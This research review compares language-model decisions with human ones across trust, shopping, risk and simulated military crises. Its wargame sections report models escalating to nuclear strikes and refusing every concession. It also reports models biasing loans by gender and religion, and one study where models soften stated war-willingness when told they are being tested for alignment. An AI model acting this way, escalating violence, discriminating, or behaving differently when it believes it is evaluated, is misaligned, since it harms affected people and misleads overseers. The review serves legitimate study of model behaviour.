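Decisions about trust rely on descriptions of someone's character, which are vaguer than the few facts listed about each patient in a kidney case. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulations with models from OpenAI and Google and gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people. Each participant read about a person and made one of five decisions: how to rate them as a senior manager, how much to lend them, how much to donate to their non-profit, how many days to travel with them as a guide, or how many hours to leave children with them. The descriptions varied the person's competence, benevolence (kindness towards others) and integrity, along with age, gender and religion.

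Models and people used the same basic criteria. Both gave higher ratings to anyone whose description suggested competence, benevolence or integrity, and in most scenarios competence and integrity led to more generous decisions. But the models reacted more strongly. Changing a manager's description from low to high competence raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57.

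Lerman and Dover conclude that models apply these criteria more rigidly. The correlations between competence and trust support this for some decisions but not for others:

| Decision | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a manager | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Days with a trip guide | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hours with a babysitter | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Size of a loan | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Size of a donation | 0.27 | 0.02 |

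Competence predicted people's ratings of managers slightly better than it predicted GPT-5's. The large gaps are in the babysitting and money decisions.

A low correlation doesn't prove that people gave competence little weight. Suppose people and models all give $1,000 more to a competent founder than to an incompetent one. If a model's donations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $200, the correlation between competence and donations is 0.93. If people's donations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $3,000, because some people are richer or more generous than others, the correlation falls to 0.16, even though they give competence the same weight. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that their human data mix different individuals, while the simulations run the same model repeatedly.

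How people and models connected competence, kindness and honesty is better evidence of a difference. People who rated someone as more competent also tended to rate them as kinder and more honest, which psychologists call a halo effect. Models kept the traits more separate. Lerman describes the people in the study as "messy and holistic" in the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

The models' decisions also changed with age, gender and religion, most of all when money was involved. Most models suggested lending about $5,000 more to a man than to an otherwise identical woman. Suggested loans were about $2,000 to $14,000 larger for Jewish applicants than for Christian ones, depending on the model. Being 60 rather than 20 raised the suggested donation by as much as $1,700. In the babysitter and guide scenarios, demographic effects were small for most models, though one Gemini model trusted a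 60-year-old guide less than a 20-year-old one. Testing one model on one decision would therefore reveal little about how other models treat people.

Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent demographic effects in people than in models, but the human sample may have been too small to detect some real effects. If the 1,000 people were spread evenly across the scenarios, each scenario had about 200. If the loans they chose had a standard deviation of $20,000, a comparison of 100 loans to men with 100 loans to women would have a margin of error of about $5,500, enough to hide a $5,000 bias. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models have these biases than that people don't.

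### Matching choices from different processes

Models can also make the same choices as people while adjusting the weight they give each consideration differently. In the product study by Sun and colleagues, cues that presented a purchase as a treat pushed all 12 models towards the premium product. The theory predicts that such cues increase the weight on quality and reduce the weight on price. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the pairings of a model with a type of cue. In another 62%, only one of the two weights changed as predicted, and in the remaining 12%, both changed in the opposite direction.

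A cue can change a choice in the predicted way without changing how much weight each consideration gets. A fine kitchen knife is 2 points better than a plain one and costs $5 more. A shopper who gives quality a weight of 2 and price a weight of 1 doesn't buy the fine one (4 − 5 = −1). Then a message encourages her to treat herself. It might raise her weight on quality to 2.5 and lower her weight on price to 0.9, or it might leave both weights alone and add a flat 1.5 points to anything luxurious. Either change raises the fine knife's score to 0.5, so she buys it.

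Now the shop offers her a knife that is 5 points better than the plain one and costs $12 more. It scores 1.7 with the new weights, so she buys it, but −0.5 with the flat bonus, so she doesn't. Someone who had seen only her first purchase couldn't have predicted this choice. Sun and colleagues therefore varied price and quality separately, in small steps, and measured how much each step changed the models' choices.

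The cues moved the models most when they had been undecided, so the models weren't just adding a flat bonus. This fits the first stage of the theory, in which a shopper works out what kind of purchase it is before comparing prices. Examples earlier in the prompt had a similar effect. When all eight involved treats, the models chose the premium option in a neutral question 74% of the time, compared with 49% when all eight involved practical purchases. The models classified purchases much as the theory's shopper does, but they didn't then weigh price and quality the same way.

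More capable models didn't reliably match the theory's predictions more closely. The largest of Google's Gemma models in the study was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest. When four Qwen models could reason before answering, all four showed the predicted weights only when the cue told them outright what to focus on.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared a model directly with people and found a similar pattern in joint decisions. They ran 800 agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B, through a foraging game that 764 people had played. Players chose among nine locations, and the more distant ones offered a larger reward but a greater risk of being caught by a predator. After practising alone, players worked in pairs. Each predicted their partner's choice and then made their own, and the pair went to the midpoint between their two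 choices and shared the result. Persona prompts made some agents cautious and others bold.

In pairs of people and in pairs of agents, the cautious and bold players moved towards each other. The bold player moved further in pairs of people, while the cautious player moved further in pairs of agents. When the researchers estimated how much weight players gave to their partner's outcome, the average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. For 42% of agents, the estimate was zero or below.

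People also responded to each other from round to round, tending to move closer if their partner had just done so. The agents showed no detectable response of this kind. An agent that shifts towards its partner early and stays there can have the same average position as a person who keeps adjusting, but it won't follow if the partner later moves.

People and AI agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.08 for people and 0.03 for agents. People who gave their partner more weight showed less of this bias, but among agents that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners were. An agent's account of who was responsible would therefore be a poor guide to how willing it was to compromise.

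Okada and colleagues tested only one model, Llama, paired only with itself, and the persona prompts may have made it more rigid. They needed the personas because without them the agents were too alike, with attitudes to risk that varied only a little more than half as much as people's.

### Attitudes to risk

A pilot may fly into a storm because they don't mind the danger or because they haven't noticed it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these two explanations. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Each model and person rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. They then fitted a curve that predicts the decision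 from the danger rating. They used the curve's average height as an attitude score from 1 to 5, which compares models and people as if they had all seen the same danger.

Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task but the most cautious in the patient and investment tasks.

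The models' scores also fell within a narrow part of the human range. Sun, Min and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes models towards an average attitude. But six people picked at random would also usually cover a narrower range than a hundred, about half as wide if attitudes follow a bell curve. In the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?*, co-author Eric Jing Du says that a later project by his group found variation among models similar to that among people. He also reports that models' attitudes changed significantly after training on human feedback. This supports the idea that post-training affects attitudes, but not that it makes all models alike.

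Some newer models may be consistent simply because they compare average payoffs. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average, and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. A cautious chooser will give up the gamble for much less than 10. GPT-4.1 switched to the guaranteed amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. Because the offers came in whole tokens, the method would put the switching point of a chooser who only compares averages at 9.5.

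Rewording the question or changing the order of the options had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models calculate the average payoff, which doesn't change with the wording. The results from older models support this explanation, because those models came closer to the average when they saw all the offers together or reasoned step by step, both of which make the calculation easier. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other three and less consistent, as its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or one at a time.

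The calculation doesn't explain every choice. When gambles were worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk. When they were worth $10 million on average, it would accept about 8% less for a certain payment. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10% less at the lower stakes and 24% less at the higher stakes. People also become more cautious as the stakes rise, but without a human sample we can't tell whether the models do so to the same degree.

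Some models also chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 switched to the certain amount 1.8 tokens earlier when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction, which is consistent, but someone who dislikes risk might reasonably object to a model treating their tokens exactly like its own.

### Mistakes and greater consistency

A choice can be consistent and still wrong. A lender who adds $14,000 to every loan for members of one religion is consistent, but religion isn't a reason to lend someone more. It helps to distinguish between a model responding to something irrelevant and a model giving a relevant fact unusual weight.

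The demographic effects on loans are mistakes of the first kind, and so is a switching point that depends on how the offers appear on the page. In some cases people make the same mistake. One cue in the product study was that the model was paying with a gift card and could keep any unspent balance. That gives a shopper no reason to buy a more expensive knife, but models chose the premium product more often than when they paid from a bank account. Similar changes affect people, so a model that ignored the cue would be more sensible but less human-like.

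Judging competence and honesty separately can also be an improvement, since a description of someone's skill isn't evidence that they tell the truth. Comparing average payoffs works well over many small gambles. Someone who takes 9 tokens for certain instead of a gamble that pays 10 on average loses about 1,000 tokens over 1,000 rounds. It is much less sensible to compare averages when deciding whether to risk one's life savings on a single gamble, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling the money would help.

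The kidney choices are harder to classify. Some people consider each of age, drinking and dependants relevant, and we can't tell from the choices alone that putting drinking first is a mistake. But it is hard to defend letting one attribute override every combination of the others. Few people who favour younger patients would let a two-year age difference outweigh a large difference in health.

### Which view gains

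These experiments most strongly support the view that models have their own patterns of judgement. Models respond in an orderly way to price, quality, competence and danger, but the weight they give each factor varies from model to model and often differs from the weight people give it. Grok 4's results show that a pattern found in one task may not hold in another.

Models are better stand-ins for people when identifying which considerations matter than when estimating how much they matter. A researcher could use a model to guess that people will lend more to a competent borrower, but not to estimate how much more. The model would also be least reliable where people disagree, which is often where researchers most want an answer.

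If the embodiment view is right, models should differ most from people where people fear harm, loss or regret. The models' refusal to flip a coin to decide who gets a kidney fits that prediction, since they won't have to live with the decision. But the weight they gave to different considerations also departed from the theory of human choice in ordinary shopping, where there is little to fear. And several models became more cautious as the stakes rose, although they had no money to lose.

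## How do models and human experts decide in simulated crises?

An official in a military crisis has to choose an aim, act on incomplete reports, and weigh soldiers' lives against the risk of a wider war. Researchers study these decisions with wargames, in which players take the roles of officials, read a briefing about an invented conflict and decide what their side does. The organisers then tell them what happened, and the players decide again.

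Armed forces have long used wargames for planning, so researchers can compare models with people who know military planning. Players can usually combine many actions, from diplomacy to missile strikes, and the games have no predefined correct answer.

### Experts and models in the same standoff

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison. Its crisis game is set in 2026. An American destroyer has broken down near the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to it and have fired light weapons at an American helicopter. The players advise the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

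In the first of two moves, players set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon that can choose its own targets. In the second, players have to respond after the weapon has fired on the militia and killed people, which happens whatever they advised in the first move. The two moves offer 21 actions in total, and players can select as many as they like. The researchers designed the game so that no choice, including doing nothing, is best.

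The final version of the study by Lamparth and colleagues has 214 human players with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, working in 48 teams. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the earlier number, 107. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games. In each game, a single model wrote the conversation of a six-person team and then filled in the team's form.

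| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a restrained move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The first column counts actions for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference, but this comparison could miss fairly large gaps. With 48 expert teams and 80 simulated ones, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for an action that half of the teams choose. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 has the highest count, but it chose to fire at the Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did.

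In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human experts did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets, as long as a person decided when to fire. In the second move, all three models favoured increasing defence production more than the experts did, but they had no other preference in common.

GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have put nearly all the weight on the first priority, protecting American lives.

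The models were also less aggressive when they skipped the simulated conversation and simply stated the team's choices. With about 1,050 words of conversation per move, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o exceeded it. But all three also selected more actions, which took them further from the human teams.

In these conversations, each simulated player made about one short statement and usually agreed with the others, even when the prompt told them to disagree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They conclude that the models weren't just writing a discussion to fit a decision they had already made, because longer conversations led to different choices.

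### Teams of pacifists and sociopaths

If a model can stand in for a group of experts, its choices should change with the people in the group. Lamparth and colleagues gave the models each player's age, gender, education and professional background. Varying the mix of backgrounds did not significantly change any of the models' actions.

The researchers then tried extreme descriptions, making every player a "strict pacifist" in some games and an "aggressive sociopath" in others. For all three models, the choices still didn't differ significantly between the two versions in either move. Eighty games per version may be too few to detect a small effect, but a real team of pacifists would surely respond to an order to open fire very differently from a team of sociopaths.

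The result may be partly because one model had to write all six characters. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that giving each player a separate, specially trained model might help, though it would cost much more. Similarly, in the potion study, a student persona did little to change how GPT-5 chose its goals.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model able to mirror human play would capture how weird people are. The 2024 models did not mirror human play, because the very different people they simulated played alike.

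### A game in which the people were more aggressive

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted from the same Stanford scenario. One team of people and an unmodified GPT-4 managed the crisis separately. Staff members played China and responded to the team's and GPT-4's decisions turn by turn.

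The human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly looked for ways to limit the confrontation, such as proposing high-level talks. After China attacked an American satellite, GPT-4 explored legal remedies, while the human team told China it considered the attack an act of war. But GPT-4 signalled some willingness to escalate late in the game, when Chinese forces built up.

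China backed down against the human team. Against GPT-4, it attacked two island groups in preparation for invading Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones think the human team's firmness probably influenced China's choices, but they list reasons for doubt. The players representing China were Americans, and they weren't fully separated from the human team's discussions. There was only one game, so a different group of people might have produced a different contrast.

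Some of the gap arose because GPT-4 and the human team thought of different options. GPT-4's long lists of recommendations included ideas the team hadn't considered, such as evacuation plans and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had suggested them. In those cases, their priorities may have been similar to the model's, but they were concentrating on what seemed most urgent.

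The two studies conflict less than they appear to. GPT-4 was also reluctant to shoot first in the game by Lamparth and colleagues, and the two studies gave it different instructions. Lamparth's group asked it to imitate a team of people as accurately as possible, which tests how well a model can predict people. The George Mason organisers asked it to play the officials and make recommendations, which is closer to a test of what the model itself tends to do.

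### Models playing against one another

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with no human participants. Their summary for Stanford HAI, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), describes eight copies of a model each running an invented nation. On each simulated day, every nation chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

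The study tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated, and some games ended in nuclear strikes. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews the study, no model reduced tensions over the course of a 14-day game. The only base model tested, a version of GPT-4, was the most aggressive and erratic. The study has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether eight officials given the same 27 options would also have started an arms race.

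Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with newer models. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers and chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model announced what it would do before choosing its action, so it could bluff. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
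|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical weapons in 95% of the games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75% for the same study.

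GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and usually let its opponent gain ground. With a deadline, it used them in every game. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

No model chose any of the eight options that meant giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was "Return to Start Line", which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests the models may have regarded any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

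Some of the escalation came from the program, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more forceful one to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such a replacement, while Gemini chose it once. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly describes the accidents as models going further than their own reasoning supported.

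Payne attributes a personality to each model, calling Claude "a calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman". The models did behave differently, but their prompts also described the leaders they were playing, one of whom was supposed to be unpredictable. In a game between two copies of Claude, the copy playing that leader wrote about using its "unpredictable reputation" to keep the other side guessing, so a character description can enter a model's reasoning when it plays just one person. Payne didn't run the same games with different descriptions, so we don't know how much the descriptions changed the models' choices.

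### Why models look cautious in one game and aggressive in another

**The aim of the game** may explain much of why AI models escalate in simulated crises. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers also told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

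League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players describe any move they liked, while Payne's offered a menu, and they acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered. But some of Payne's scenarios put similar pressure on the model with the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to threaten a nuclear strike.

**The prompt** can have the opposite effect. In November 2025, the George Mason institute had a model play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model only as "ChatGPT 4.0". The model blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged video footage, without starting open conflict.

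The attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of this realistic, but thought the model too logical and measured for the Kremlin. It never made a nuclear threat or overreacted. However, the prompt penalised escalation and did not mention Vladimir Putin's temperament, so the organisers had largely asked for this restraint. No human team played Russia, so the experts were comparing the model with their own picture of Russian leaders.

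Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly reduce models' stated willingness to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average fell.

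The sentence also changed which factors most affected the models' choices. Each scenario gave high or low forecasts for five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but on only eight with it. Civilian victims had the largest effect on the other 12 when the sentence was included. This was mainly because the chance of success lost influence, as the weight on civilian victims hardly changed on average. A wargame whose prompt mentions safety or values could therefore make a model look more humane than it would be in another setting.

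**The choice of model** matters even when the prompts are the same. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test of eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Scale AI developed the test with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the crisis scenarios, some models recommended a nuclear option about 8% of the time and others about 23%. When the researchers asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of questions on average, so a single game can easily misrepresent a model.

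The models' answers also depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pressed for a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. A model that is unaffected by the label "pacifist" may still respond strongly to a country's name, perhaps because its training data includes a lot about how that country behaves. Scale AI didn't report how people answered the same questions.

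The scoring can also affect which side looks more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted the number of de-escalating actions from the number of aggressive ones. In the second move, they counted every option as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives, so a team that only gathered foreign intelligence would get the same score as a team that only invaded. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are subjective and use them only to compare players. But simulated conversations led the models to choose more options, and most of the available options counted as aggressive, so some of the increase in aggression may just reflect the larger number of choices. Jaffer and Jones used no such score and judged the two sides by reading their recommendations.

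### Experts in a game don't face a real war either

Nobody dies when an expert orders a strike in a wargame. The embodiment view suggests that real stakes are what make people careful, but a wargame has no real stakes for people or for models.

How much the lack of real danger matters depends on what is being compared. Lamparth and colleagues compared people and models in the same game, so the lack of danger doesn't undermine their comparison and can't explain the gaps they found. The experts may still have behaved more like people with something to lose, because colleagues were watching and they could draw on years of experience in which mistakes had consequences.

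The objection is much more serious for conclusions about real crises. League and Dawson point out that games push players towards action in a way that real crises don't. Suppose experts open fire in 30% of games but would do so in only 10% of real crises, and a model opens fire in 20% of both. The model would look more cautious than the experts in games, but it would be twice as likely as them to open fire in a real crisis.

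Payne's comparison with history has the same weakness. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while his models used them in most games. But people playing his game, with a deadline and a winner, might also use them far more often than real leaders have. Payne adds that 80 years is a short record and that the world may have been lucky. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis. In the article by Jacobs, Tong Zhao of Princeton University goes further and says that models may not understand "stakes" as people do.

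An older case suggests that the game isn't the whole explanation. When computer models replaced some of the human players in early US military wargames, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased, according to a history cited by Lamparth and colleagues. The human players faced no real war either, yet they held back more than the computers did. Those computers ran simple programs not trained on human writing, so the result may not carry over to language models. Having experts play Payne's game, with the same menu and deadlines, would directly test how much the game explains.

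## Does the lack of a body explain the differences?

Lu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's neglect of rest and exercise partly to its lack of a body, and Payne suggests that his models may have lacked the fear that restrained real leaders. In most explanations of this kind, models' lack of bodily experience makes their concepts differ from people's, which in turn makes their choices differ. The evidence gets weaker at each step. A body could also affect choices without changing any concepts, since a tired person has a reason to lie down that a rested person lacks, even if both understand tiredness equally well.

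### Senses, control and needs

"Embodiment" can mean sensory input, control of a body, or needs that can go unmet. These are easy to confuse because healthy people have all three, but a person or machine can have some without the others. A person paralysed from the neck down sees, hears and gets hungry but controls little of their body. A robot vacuum cleaner senses walls and steers around them, but it loses nothing if its battery runs out.

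Training a model on images gives it only visual input. A photograph of a treadmill shows what the machine looks like, but it doesn't give the model practice at running or a reason to want rest afterwards.

Robots control a body, but Pezzulo and colleagues point out that those built on language models learn mostly from data people have selected for them. Animals also have needs, and must keep their internal state within limits to survive.

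Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that a living body is different because it has to keep maintaining itself and can fail for good. A phone can give increasingly urgent warnings as its battery drains, but if the battery runs out, its owner can plug it in the next day and it will work as before. Movement matters less in their view, because choosing where to step is the same kind of problem as choosing the next word. They conclude that a program unable to move could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. The argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but it gives a reason to doubt that cameras and limbs alone would make a model choose as people do.

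Today's language models therefore lack bodily needs, but not all of them lack sensory input. They also learn a great deal about bodily experience from what people write about sore feet, hangovers and burnt tongues. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that text contains the products of human experience, and that models use these without having the experience themselves.

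### How much bodily knowledge do models get from text?

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words, using ratings that thousands of people had given for two earlier projects. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience something through a particular sense, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. Five were about movement, for example how much people experience "flower" using their torso.

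The models rated the same words under the same instructions. The researchers measured how closely each model agreed with individual people, and how closely those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Training included images | Other features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Movement features (of 5) |
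|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models matched people most closely on features that don't involve the body, but GPT-4 also did surprisingly well on some that do. For taste, the gap between its agreement with people and people's agreement with one another was only 0.05 standard deviations. The gap for Gemini, which was trained on images as well as text, was 5.03 standard deviations.

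Matching the agreement between two people is a fairly low standard for a model, because individual ratings are noisy. Suppose that each person's ratings combine a shared view with personal quirks, and that any two people's ratings correlate at 0.36. Each person's ratings then correlate with the shared view at √0.36, or 0.6. A model whose ratings also correlate with the shared view at only 0.6 would correlate with each person's ratings at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which meets the standard.

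An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), avoids this problem by reporting correlations with the average human rating. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the seven other features and 0.57 for the sensory and movement features together. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.64 and 0.35.

Ningyu Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about text in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word. After 24 worked examples, the model answered correctly 89% of the time. They then compared its internal activity for different concepts to estimate how similarly it represented them. These estimates correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, against 0.46 for an older method that gives each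 word a fixed list of numbers. When people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, the estimates predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The two groups measured different things. A model can place lemons near limes and far from hammers without capturing how strongly people associate lemons with the mouth. Judgements of similarity also depend on what objects are for and what category they belong to, and people often write about both.

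Two studies from 2026 suggest that text contains more sensory information than the models' own ratings show. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Mandarin rated 3,000 words on the same 11 senses and body parts. The researchers then predicted these ratings from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from which words appear near each other in text. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

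The predictions from text matched people's ratings in this study about as well as another group of people's ratings did, in an earlier Chinese study. The correlation was 0.62 in both cases. The comparison is rough because the earlier study covered only 664 nouns.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) did something similar with 34,110 English words and phrases in *Words that make SENSE*. Giving every word the average rating produced a mean squared error of 0.028. Predicting the ratings from word embeddings reduced this to 0.016, which means the predictions explained about 43% of the variation between words (1 − 0.016 ÷ 0.028). The errors were smallest for taste and smell, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Chinese result. Most words have almost no taste or smell, so a program can keep its error low by predicting a number near zero every time, but this wouldn't give it a high correlation.

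Both teams fitted their programs to human ratings, so they showed that patterns of word use contain the information, but not that a language model uses it when it answers a question.

Extra training can bring a model's judgements of the sensory and motor similarities between words closer to people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. On a test set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58, so much of what the model learned carried over between languages.

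This training gave the model no body or new senses. Before the training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. Defenders of the embodiment view can reply that the training ratings came from people with bodies, so the model was still relying on their experience. The improvement also depended on the format. After training on a question-and-answer task about the senses, the model's ratings were no better than before on 5 of the 11 features, so it may have learned more about how people fill in a rating scale than about what their experiences are like.

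The models' ratings matched people's less closely for sensory and bodily features than for other features, which supports the middle step of the chain. But Wu and colleagues' result makes it hard to argue that a model needs a body to match people's ratings of those features more closely.

### Does a difference in concepts change what models do?

A model may have learned how people experience something and still not use that knowledge unless asked. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models listed four properties or situations they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

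The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and verbal associations. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The nouns came from a German study and the models received English translations, which may have lowered the correlation. But a second experiment, based on a different human study, had a similar result: the best model scored 0.33, against 0.91 for people.

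The same models did much better when they rated nouns on scales that named the feature, such as emotion or colour. The best reached 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models gave ratings closer to people's, but the properties they listed freely were not reliably closer. The models therefore contain much of what people know about these concepts, but they list different properties when no feature is named. Su and Cardie similarly found that models could often recognise ambiguous questions but rarely asked for clarification.

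The detailed results only partly support the embodiment view. Models gave far more verbal associations than people and mentioned emotions and internal states far less often. But their overall share of answers about senses and movement, which a lack of sensory experience should have reduced most, was close to people's. The shortage of answers about emotions fits better with a lack of needs. It could also come from post-training, if developers reward assistants for a neutral tone.

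The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. This might be because they all lack bodies, but it might also be because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar post-training.

Listing what "art" brings to mind is very different from making a decision. The room study by Lu and colleagues comes closer, because GPT-4o had to come up with things to do. It hardly ever suggested activities with the treadmill or the coat hangers. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't grasp how people can physically use objects, but any recent model can explain what a treadmill is for. As with the abstract nouns, knowing what a treadmill does is separate from thinking of using it.

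The embodiment view predicts this result, but the result doesn't show that the missing body was the cause. Lu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, through text, and had no comparison system with a body or richer senses. Unlike GPT-4o, their participants had bodies, but they also had memories of real living rooms and had never been through post-training. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

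The lack of a body also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro came much closer to people than GPT-5 did in the potion game, since neither model has a body. Whatever caused that gap could also account for much of the difference between GPT-5 and people.

### Other explanations for the missing sofa

Lu and colleagues themselves raise **post-training** as a rival explanation, since rewarding engaging answers discourages a model from proposing to rest or clean. They see a conflict between building a model that is good at creative work and one that reproduces the often mundane things people do.

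**GPT-4o's lack of boredom and fatigue** may be a simpler explanation. The participants had filled in several psychological questionnaires before the task, and some may have wanted a rest. This explanation fits the embodiment view if "embodiment" includes needs, but it doesn't involve a poor understanding of objects, and adding a camera wouldn't give the model those needs.

**Having nothing at stake** is a weaker explanation here than it first seems, because neither GPT-4o nor the participants, who only imagined the room, had to carry out their ideas. The participants may still have drawn on habits they formed when effort and embarrassment were real. The explanation is stronger for decisions that people normally expect to live with, such as who gets a kidney.

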